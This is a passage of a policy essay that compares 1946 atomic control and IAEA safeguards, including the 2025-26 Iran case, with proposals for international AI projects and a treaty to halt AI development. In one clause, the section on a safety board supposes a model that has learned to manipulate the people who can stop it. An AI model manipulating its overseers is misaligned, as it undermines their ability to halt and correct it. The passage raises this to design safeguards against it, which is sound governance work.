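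The Soviet position did shift. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by the historian David Holloway, describes cables in which Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Gromyko also accepted majority votes on inspectors' routine decisions. But the Soviet Union would agree only to periodic inspections of declared plants, and the UN commission's majority said that it virtually ignored the problem of hidden ones. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious", and the Soviet Union never accepted it.

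### Who has to go first

Both governments said they wanted to abolish atomic weapons and establish some international control, but they disagreed over which should come first. The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, according to declassified US figures, though the number was secret at the time. The Soviet Union had none, but it had kept a large army while the United States sent most of its soldiers home.

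Baruch left the exact stages to the treaty. If the authority had taken over in the order that the consultants outlined, with the American bombs going last, the risks would have been roughly these:

| Stage | Who holds bombs | Who is inspected | What the US loses if the Soviet Union stops | What the Soviet Union loses if the US stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The US | Nobody | Some secret theory | Very little |
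| Control of uranium | The US, which may still be making more | Every member's territory and mines | Its knowledge of raw materials | Secrecy about its territory and mines |
| Control of plants | The US | Plants and laboratories everywhere | Much of its lead in know-how | Time it could have spent on its own bomb |
| Disposal of bombs | Nobody | Every member | Its arsenal | Security, if the US can rebuild faster |

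During the second and third stages the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs. Barnard and colleagues assured Americans that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any time in the transition, which was also what the Soviet Union had to fear.

The Americans were taking some risk too. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might help a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb do so up to a year sooner. Once the authority had put plants on Soviet soil, the Soviet government could seize them. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

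Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, before any agreement on how to inspect. Soviet negotiators conceded that a second agreement, on control, was not guaranteed. If the Soviet Union had then rejected controls, the United States would have lost its arsenal but kept the plants and expertise to build more. Meanwhile, the Soviet army would have been the strongest force in Europe. The proposal was also risky for Moscow, because without inspectors it could not have checked that the Americans had destroyed every bomb.

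A staged agreement holds only if, at every stage, each side expects to gain more by continuing than by stopping with what it already has. Smaller steps can help. For example, the United States could have stopped making bombs when the uranium survey began, then given up three of its nine bombs after each of three later stages. The consultants had left open when production should stop. But in the negotiations, the United States never specified which safeguards would be enough for it to give up its weapons.

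Smaller steps would still have required someone to decide when each one was complete. The commission's majority wanted the commission itself to decide, and the Soviet Union had only one reliable ally on it.

### Ten votes to none

On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based largely on Baruch's proposals, including the ban on vetoes. The vote was ten to none, according to a *New York Herald Tribune* dispatch (Kihss, 1946). The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

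In a body with those 12 members, the Soviet Union and Poland would have needed five more votes for a majority. The General Assembly approved the plan in 1948 by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The veto was the Soviet Union's only dependable protection in the UN, and Baruch wanted to remove it on the question that mattered most. An authority that answered to the same majority would have decided where to build plants, who received fuel and whose reactors were too dangerous. Its surveyors could also have learned where Soviet industry was vulnerable to attack.

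The Soviet Union could not treat the authority as neutral, because it had good reason to expect to lose close decisions. The United States would hardly have accepted an authority in which it had two votes out of twelve. The vote does not prove that the authority would have been biased, since Egypt and Mexico, for instance, may have preferred the plan to an arms race.

The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, returned the report to the commission in March 1947. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, calls the plan a dead letter by early that year, although the talks continued. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly suspended the commission's work that November.

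### Whether any version could have passed

Historians disagree about how much the American terms mattered. Holloway notes that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and that he wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was speaking long after the events and had his own record to defend, but his account fits what Stalin did.

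Wu puts more weight on American mistakes. In her account, American officials tried to make the plan work technically but hardly asked whether the Soviet Union could accept it. They thought the Soviet Union would need 5 to 25 years to build a bomb, so they believed they could hold out for their own terms. In July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States also tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

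Two other historians in Wu's study identify possible openings for agreement. Bernhard Bechhoefer argues that Baruch's stand on the veto let the Soviet Union reject the plan "for the wrong reason". He thinks Baruch could at least have explored the Soviet offer of majority voting on routine matters. Joseph Lieberman, later a US senator, suggests that accepting Soviet dominance in Eastern Europe might have won a concession on inspectors. But he also points out that the original plan asked Russia to open up its society in return for a technology it could develop alone within a few years.

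The consultants seem to have been sincere. They expected the American monopoly to disappear within 5 to 20 years, so exchanging it for international control made sense even for a selfish country. Truman's sincerity is harder to judge, since he would give up the bombs only under conditions that his government never fully defined. Bechhoefer observes that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance would have left the demobilised United States "naked", though he does not explicitly question American motives.

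Dropping the veto clause would have removed one Soviet objection, but the Soviet Union also opposed foreign ownership and permanent inspectors, which were the core of the plan. Stalin was already building a bomb, so probably no version that included them could have passed. A weaker agreement might have passed, but it would have relied on the kind of inspection the consultants had judged inadequate. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded a decade later, inspects nuclear plants without owning them.

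### What AI writers take from it

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several ways researchers have used the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that the shock of the bomb led governments to consider proposals they would normally have dismissed as naive, which suggests a crisis could do the same for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) revive the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control, a forerunner of current proposals for a joint AI project. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) warn that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

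The 1946 case supports the warning more than the hope, because governments considered the radical plan for years without adopting it. The warning also applies to selling the most advanced AI chips only to a US-led project among allies. China would have even less reason to trust that project than the Soviet Union had to trust the UN, where the Soviets at least had a vote.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that the comparison with AI is weak. Atomic energy depends on specific materials found unevenly around the world, and bombs are expensive and hard to hide, while AI weapons may be neither. This objection applies less to training the largest models, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips. An authority could treat an undeclared data centre much as the consultants would have treated an undeclared mine.

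The comparison is even weaker once a model exists. A country that seized an atomic plant might have needed a year to make a bomb, and other countries could have used that time to respond. Stolen weights don't require that year of work, so spreading data centres among rivals would provide much less warning. AI also has no good equivalent of denatured fuel. The consultants thought restoring the fuel would take a fairly large industrial effort, but someone with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Because weights are easy to copy, it is also very hard to prove that a government has deleted its last copy.

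An agreement on AI may be easier in one respect. In 1946 the United States had to give up a weapon, while the Soviet Union had to give up only the prospect of one. The United States and China both have advanced models now. They could stop comparable training runs on the same day and admit inspectors on the same day, so neither would have to disarm first. But the leading country would keep its better models during the halt, and the other might demand that it stop using them before any inspectors arrived.

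## The International Atomic Energy Agency: an inspector that does not own what it inspects

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in Vienna in 1957, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The countries keep the material and the plants. The agency owns almost none of the world's uranium, whereas the authority that the United States proposed in 1946 would have owned it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed sites in Iran under the agency's inspection, and the agency has since lost track of enough uranium for about ten bombs.

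### How the agency divides the work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. The other members must accept "safeguards", the agency's system of accounts and inspections. Four bodies share the work:

- Each state owns its nuclear material and plants, and declares them to the agency.
- The agency's inspectors check the declaration and look for anything missing from it.
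- The Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member states, decides whether the state has complied.
- The UN Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions or authorise force.

Neither the inspectors nor the Board can close a country's own plant or confiscate its uranium. Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board can cut off the agency's aid and ask for the return of anything the agency supplied. It can also recommend that the members suspend the country's membership rights.

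Inspectors audit nuclear material much as an accountant audits a warehouse. For any period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 100 kg and ships out 80 kg. It should have 520 kg left, so if inspectors measure 515 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for. The cause could be inaccurate scales, residue in the pipes or theft. The agency considers 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, roughly enough for one bomb, and uses that amount as its benchmark for highly enriched uranium. Seals and cameras help inspectors tell whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

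### One finding, from declaration to referral

Iran has had a standard safeguards agreement since 1974, so it must declare all its nuclear material. In 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The agency later asked about four places that Iran had not declared. The IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors visited three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at each. They did not visit the fourth because earlier clearing and levelling had left nothing worth sampling.

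Iran answered in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that one site had produced sodium sulphate, that another stored detergents and scrap, and that saboteurs had probably contaminated the sites. The agency found these explanations not technically credible. It also found that the material accounts did not balance for some undeclared experiments with uranium metal at a laboratory between 1995 and 2000.

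Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board must tell the state to correct the problem and must notify all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. In Iran's case, the Board first passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 asking the country to cooperate. In the last one, it also asked the director general, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), and concluded that the undeclared sites had belonged to a secret, organised programme that ran until the early 2000s.

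On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran non-compliant. *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations* (Murphy, 2025) reports that 19 states voted in favour, 11 abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 broke its agreement and that the agency could not verify that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons. It also found that Grossi's inability to confirm that the programme was entirely peaceful raised questions for the Security Council.

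The finding about verification rests on Article 19 of Iran's agreement, which follows paragraph 19 of the standard text. The finding doesn't require proof that Iran diverted anything, so a state can't avoid an adverse finding by keeping inspectors out. Some researchers want the same rule for AI companies that withhold information from evaluators.

The Board then delayed reporting Iran to the Security Council. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this report mandatory in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), but acknowledge that the Board let five meetings pass without making it. On 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after its finding, the Board voted to report Iran. Giving Iran time to negotiate was a sensible aim, but the delay shows how much politics affects what happens after the inspectors finish their work.

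### Why the agency is only partly neutral

The inspectors are more neutral than the Board. They are not allowed to take instructions from any government, and the agency must hire mainly for competence and integrity. But the director general works under the Board's control, and the Board's members are governments with allies and enemies. Thirteen of the Board's seats go to the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology, overall or in their region, so the major nuclear powers always have a vote.

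Goldschmidt (2009), who used to run the agency's safeguards department, asks in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* why the Board did not report South Korea and Egypt to the Security Council after their cases came up in 2004 and 2005. South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Both countries cooperated once the agency raised the matter, which may explain the leniency, but both were also partners of the United States. Without an agreed definition of non-compliance, it is hard to tell which fact counted for more. By 2022 there had been only six cases of formal non-compliance, according to VCDNP (2022), a think tank in Vienna.

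The agency has no spies, so it depends partly on what governments choose to tell it. Its inspectors collected the uranium particles themselves, so Iran was exaggerating when it complained in June 2025 that the case against it came entirely from claims by Israel, an enemy that had assassinated its nuclear scientists. The agency can also reject bad intelligence. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, it told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were fakes, and that it had found no sign of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme.

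Even so, a government that supplies intelligence influences where inspectors look. Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, has never joined the NPT, so Iran could not have inspectors search Israel's sites in return.

The agency also has to promote nuclear energy, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did. The conflict between promotion and inspection seems milder at the agency, because it does not license national reactors and has no nuclear programme of its own to protect. Its help with nuclear power, medicine and farming is part of what countries without nuclear weapons get in return for accepting inspectors.

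The most serious limit is that the treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because they tested them before 1967. Safeguards have covered only material meant for peaceful use, as an early IAEA guide explains, and these five countries choose which of their civilian plants to open. They also hold the vetoes on the Security Council, so no finding by the agency can lead to UN sanctions against any of them, or against a country that one of them is determined to protect.

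### Iran after the finding

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's vote, as Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) notes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The Board finds Iran non-compliant |
| 13 June | Israel starts bombing; the United States joins on 22 June |
| Late June | Iran suspends cooperation with the agency by law |
| 9 September | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
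| Late September | UN sanctions on Iran return |
| 20 November | The Board demands an account of Iran's uranium, and Iran cancels the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again and kill Iran's supreme leader |
| 9 September | The Board reports Iran to the Security Council |

Iran suspended cooperation because the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA Board replied a year later in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran could not unilaterally suspend its safeguards agreement.

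The UN sanctions on Iran returned through a procedure that a veto could not block. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had limited its programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. If any party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. Russia and China objected and still dispute its legality, but they could not stop it. Rival powers can therefore agree in advance to give up the protection of a veto, though this procedure relied on a government's complaint rather than the agency's findings.

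The 2026 referral has no such procedure behind it. The Board approved it 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. New penalties are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that both governments had joined Iran in condemning the referral. When the Board last reported Iran, in 2006, the Council ordered the country to halt some nuclear work and then imposed sanctions.

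Inspectors returned for a time, and in November 2025 Grossi said they had visited many of the sites that the bombing had spared. According to the joint statement, they did no work inside Iran during the summer of 2026. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Grossi told a Board meeting on 19 November 2026 that the only inspections in the latest quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

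Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. At the agency's figure of 25 kg per bomb, that is enough for between ten and eleven bombs, in line with Grossi's warning of as many as ten. Iran would still have to enrich the uranium a little further and build the weapons. Inspectors should check such material every month but have not seen it for about a year and a half. The agency thinks more than 200 kg survived the bombing, in tunnels at Isfahan and at Natanz, according to Radio Farda's *شورای حکام آژانس پرونده هسته‌ای ایران را به شورای امنیت سازمان ملل*.

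There is also an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. They had planned to visit it on the day the strikes began. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where it is. Iran says it will resume inspections when the threats of further attack stop. It also refuses to send the uranium abroad. Its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said it would not remove "a single atom", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

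### When bombs follow a finding

Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, said the referral had ruined confidence in its "independence, impartiality, and credibility", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The timing looks bad, and the finding gave the attackers a useful argument, but it probably did not cause the war. Israel had been preparing its attack for months, and President Trump's 60-day limit for nuclear talks had just run out. The Board had also not accused Iran of building a bomb, and days after the bombing began, Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

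Najafi also said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. He is partly right. Iran had obstructed the investigation of the old sites for years, but inspectors were still monitoring its enriched uranium until the attack, which is why the figure is as exact as 440.9 kg. The bombing damaged the plants and caused the agency to lose track of what they had produced.

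When a country at war honestly reports where its nuclear material is, its enemies can use the report to choose targets. Foreign intelligence services already knew about Iran's main plants, so keeping inspectors out earlier would have done little to protect them. But anyone who learns where the surviving uranium is could bomb it or send soldiers to take it. When Iran asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential, it cited a United States offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran may have worse reasons for hiding the uranium, but even a government with no plan to build a bomb would have reason to protect it from attack or seizure by hiding it.

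A country can lose trust in an inspector that measures accurately and keeps secrets, because the country also wants to know that cooperating won't get it attacked. The United States and Israel could promise Iran that, but the IAEA can't, because it doesn't control its members' armed forces. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran objects less to the inspectors than to what might follow their visit. Most other countries under safeguards don't expect to be bombed, and they have kept admitting inspectors.

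### The uranium the agency does own

The agency itself holds nuclear material in one place, a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, eastern Kazakhstan. It keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, enough to run a typical large power reactor for about three years. The last shipment arrived in December 2019.

The store is a form of insurance. A country that imports reactor fuel may fear that its suppliers will cut it off in a political dispute, which gives it a reason, or an excuse, to build its own enrichment plant. Such a plant can also make material for bombs. To buy from the bank, a country must meet three conditions:

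1. It has lost its fuel supply for a power reactor and cannot replace it on the market or through another government.
2. The agency has concluded that the country has not diverted declared material, and the Board has no open safeguards issue with it.
3. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

The buyer pays the market price in advance. The director general applies the conditions without a new vote of the Board, so a hostile majority cannot simply refuse a customer. This protection is incomplete because the majority could still open a safeguards case against that customer.

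The Board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Some developing countries had feared it would be used as an argument for denying them enrichment plants, so the terms say that no country gives up any rights by using it. Donors paid the roughly $150 million cost, including $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett. Kazakhstan had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and already had a large uranium industry. Its neighbours Russia and China agreed to let the fuel cross their territory.

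Countries also accepted the agency's custody of the uranium because it is hard to misuse. It contains enough uranium-235 for more than a hundred bombs, but at a concentration below 5%, so a thief would need an enrichment plant to make it usable in weapons. Countries have been much less willing to let the agency hold material that is easier to turn into a bomb. The Statute allows the agency to require some states to deposit surplus plutonium with it, but talks on an international plutonium store ended without agreement in 1982.

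An AI version of the bank could hold computing power and a moderately capable model for countries that lose access to a foreign supplier, as British hospitals did when the US government's order took Fable 5 offline. Rival powers might accept that because it would give nobody a military lead. They would have much more reason to refuse to deposit their best models.

### Inspecting a model instead of uranium

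The agency's division of work could suit AI. Developers or governments would keep their models, inspectors would test the models, and a separate board would judge the results. The accounting equation would also work for advanced chips, because inspectors can count them. Seals and cameras might help show whether anyone had moved the chips, but checking what they are computing is harder.

The equation does not work for model weights. It can reveal the theft of 5 kg of uranium because the plant then has 5 kg less, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so material unaccounted for is zero. An inspector could verify every declared copy each month and never learn that another country also had a copy. A monthly check could also come too late, because stolen weights, unlike uranium, can be used without further processing.

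Testing is another difficulty, because it can give the inspector the capability being tested. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium, or wipe a cloth across a wall and analyse the dust, without gaining the ability to make a bomb. To find out whether a model can break into computers, an inspector has to get it to try, and if it succeeds, the inspector leaves with a list of working attacks. An inspector with access to the model's weights could copy them and keep the whole capability.

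An AI inspector would routinely have to examine material that could spread dangerous knowledge to the people who read it. The IAEA has faced this problem on a small scale. When Libya gave up its secret weapons programme in 2003 and 2004, it handed over designs for a nuclear bomb. To avoid spreading the knowledge, the agency used experts from countries that already had nuclear weapons, and the documents went to the United States under the agency's seal. This kept the designs from spreading, but only by relying on countries that were not neutral.

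The agency also has a stable standard for what counts as dangerous, because the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb depends on physics and on engineering that changes slowly. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI, and any limit on computing power would need regular revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it.

Copying the nuclear system directly would also exempt the wrong countries. IAEA inspectors under the NPT concentrate on states without nuclear weapons and do not inspect the arsenals of the strongest powers. In AI, the strongest powers are the United States and China, and their most advanced models are the main reason to want an inspector. Both would have to open military and intelligence systems to inspection, which the five nuclear powers have never done for the IAEA.

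## Proposals for an international AI project or a treaty body that can halt development

Since 2023, researchers have proposed international bodies with more power over AI than the IAEA has over uranium. Some of these bodies would build the most advanced AI themselves and ban everyone else from building it, much as the United States proposed for atomic energy in 1946. Others would only halt development. No government had adopted any of these designs by early December 2026.

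Most of these proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

### A single laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a computing limit, and cloud companies would refuse jobs that exceeded it. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about one-twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4, which was already on sale.

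The consortium would first try to build models that it could prove safe and that were as capable as existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The model weights would stay at a guarded site with no internet connection, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines and later including profits from automated work. Members would not automatically see the research, because some of it would be dangerous to share. For example, a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model could also make the largest models much more powerful.

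The consortium would therefore test its own systems, decide whether to continue and keep what it built. The paper gives no voting rule. It suggests that many countries should join the ban and few should take part in the most sensitive research, but does not say who would choose the few. In *Taking control* (2023), a second paper by Miotti, written with Akash Wasil, development goes ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have found it safe and beneficial. They do not explain what happens if the leaders disagree with the experts, or with each other.

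A body like this would be judging its own work. The proposal doesn't answer this objection directly, but it does say that the consortium would have no competitors and so could take its time. That would remove the competitive pressure that hurries companies, but other pressures would remain. Staff who had spent years on a system would want to see it run, and countries that had given up their own AI industries would want the promised benefits. The US Atomic Energy Commission had no commercial rivals either, and it still hurried to approve the Detroit reactor.

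Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses more openly. A single laboratory might find safe designs more slowly than many would, so they would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though it would be less secure. They would also lower the limit on computing power over time, as developers learned to achieve more with less of it.

### An American project that consults its allies

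In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, considers who would make decisions in a joint project between the United States, its allies and leading companies. Members could decide unanimously, give each country one vote, or weight votes by what each country paid, as the International Monetary Fund does. Because all three systems could lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, he expects the American government to decide after notifying or consulting the others.

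Allies could negotiate terms before joining, object afterwards and leave if their objections were ignored. For a few of them, leaving would be a serious threat, because a Dutch company makes machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Belfield imagines these countries starting a rival project with British and Canadian researchers and French electricity, but he doubts it would happen because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection against China.

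The computing centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies could send prompts to a central copy of the finished model, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. Belfield compares the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships reactor fuel abroad. Someone would have to check that the licence-holders did not copy the model or train it to do something dangerous.

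Belfield would give that job to a separate International AI Agency, which could also oversee the project. This improves on MAGIC because the inspectors would not work for the builders. But he expects the agency to grow out of the allies' AI safety institutes, so at first its inspectors would mostly come from governments with a stake in the project.

Belfield ranks the allied project against a purely American one and a purely private one on seven qualities. He places it first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. He accepts that it would concentrate power, but argues that rising costs are already doing so, since only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs. He adds that Congress and the courts would have to watch the project closely.

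Belfield would exclude China from the project because he considers the risk of theft too high. He argues that China would still have less to fear from it than from a secret national project, since an American president could hardly persuade allies and companies to join a surprise attack without anyone finding out. The project could also send Beijing edited test results. These measures would reassure China about secret plans, but its rivals would still pull ahead using chips it could not buy.

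### A board limited to technical safety

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes rules that would serve as an internal check on a project run by the US government alone. She takes no position on whether such a project should exist, but an international project could adopt the same rules.

Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts. They would resemble the members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, except that their decisions would bind the project. Before each major step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe enough. The steps would include:

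1. starting a large training run;
2. moving from the first stage of training to the later ones;
3. using the model inside the project;
4. giving the model access to more systems, data or computing power.

Each would need a supermajority of the board. A simple majority would be enough for smaller, reversible decisions, such as approving a new test.

Stopping would be much easier than starting. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a single contact person, who would have no dealings with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and eventually from the board. The president could also order an immediate halt. Resuming after a pause would take a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify how large, but if a five-member board used a two-thirds rule, four members would have to agree,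 so any two could keep the project stopped.

A spy or an angry employee could abuse this system by repeatedly halting work. She replies that requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit the damage. If that is still too risky, staff could request a pause instead of ordering one, though even a quick review might be too slow in an emergency.

The board would have authority only over the technical safety of training and using models, not over how to use them for strategic purposes or how to negotiate with rivals. This limit is meant to keep a few experts from gaining too much power. In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no "bright line" between the two kinds of decision. Fear of falling behind a rival could make board members accept more risk without realising it. Some uses are also hard to classify. If the government used a model to forecast events,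 the board could check whether the model invented things, but whether it was wise to rely on the forecasts would also depend on how other countries reacted.

Her design separates approval from control fairly well when the danger comes from the model itself, but much less well when it comes from the government. The board could find a hacking model safe to run inside the project, but it would then have no say over whom the government used the model to attack.

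The board might also have to refuse approval often. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody may be able to make a convincing safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that pauses are likely. A president who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the project would then want a board more willing to approve training, and under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal the president could nominate its members.

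### A treaty that halts without building

The most detailed plan for a halt is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The treaty would set these limits:

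| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Banned |

The upper limit is below the number of operations used to train the best models of 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times the limit. People could keep using models that already existed.

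Within 120 days, every member would have to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and open it to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so owners of smaller groups could not easily break the ban. Governments would look for undeclared chips using sales records, satellite images, electricity consumption, spies and whistleblowers.

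The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general AI models. Scher and colleagues say such a ban is normally a bad idea, but think a limit on computing power would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a training run at the upper limit could match one that used to take 27 times as much computing power, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is slightly more than GPT-4 took.

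The draft treaty restricts training much more than use. Its drafters say this works only if the halt comes before anyone builds a model that can do catastrophic harm or much of the work of AI research. AI now speeds up research at Anthropic enough to meet the company's own threshold, so by that reasoning a treaty signed today would probably also have to restrict how people run existing models. That would require much more intrusive inspections.

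Many people would object that tracking chips and monitoring researchers gives governments tools for repression. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the alternative is worse, because the first aligned superintelligence might otherwise be controlled by one to ten people. They would limit the new powers by law, make them transparent and put them under the control of several countries. Their argument is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because the treaty would then bring surveillance long before it prevented anything.

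### Two countries with vetoes

A Coalition Technical Body would run the treaty from day to day. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its two initial members. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

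Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council could adopt amendments without their consent. Britain or India would therefore give up advanced AI training under rules that two other governments could rewrite. The drafters defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and that a treaty with fewer decision-makers can adapt faster. They also allow for more council members.

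Under this arrangement neither rival could outvote the other, which solves a problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. But a country that cheated could also use its veto to protect itself. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese training site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. The council would have to approve the visit unanimously, and the draft does not require the accused country to abstain, so China could block it. The same applies to a finding that a member has broken the treaty. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A similar rule would suit this treaty better, though a council with only two members would need a different formula, such as letting either member order an inspection.

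Read literally, the veto also covers orders to pause a single training run, so if the technical body ordered a halt to a run that produced worrying abilities, the country doing the training could cancel the order.

Each country could still rely on its own intelligence, since the treaty forbids members to interfere with lawful surveillance from satellites and other remote sensors. As a last resort, the treaty would allow "protective actions" against a project heading for superintelligence, including cyberattacks and military strikes, and members would promise not to retaliate. To the worry that this could lead to war, Scher and colleagues respond that countries would defend themselves this way anyway, and that written conditions would make abuse less likely.

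That may be true of strikes on a small country. They mention the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but the bombing caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium. Between two nuclear powers, a promise not to retaliate would be worth very little. The treaty would probably hold between the United States and China only while both wanted the halt.

A body that builds nothing can also acquire some of the capability. The technical body could demand copies of the models that members train between the two limits. One clause would require it to pass all the information it receives to Washington and Beijing, but another would deny members access to models they did not train, so a final version would have to settle which clause prevails. The copied models would be well behind the best ones, so a leak would matter less than one from MAGIC.

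OpenAI also called, in June 2026, for an eventual international body that could coordinate frontier work or pause it. Its leaders had suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would need something like the IAEA. Yet under the domestic blueprint OpenAI published that same month in 2026, government testers could not block a release. OpenAI may have a good reason for wanting an international body to hold the stronger power, since an international pause would also bind its Chinese competitors. But endorsing an institution that may never exist is also easier for a company than accepting a regulator that Congress could create next year.

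### Who gives permission to resume

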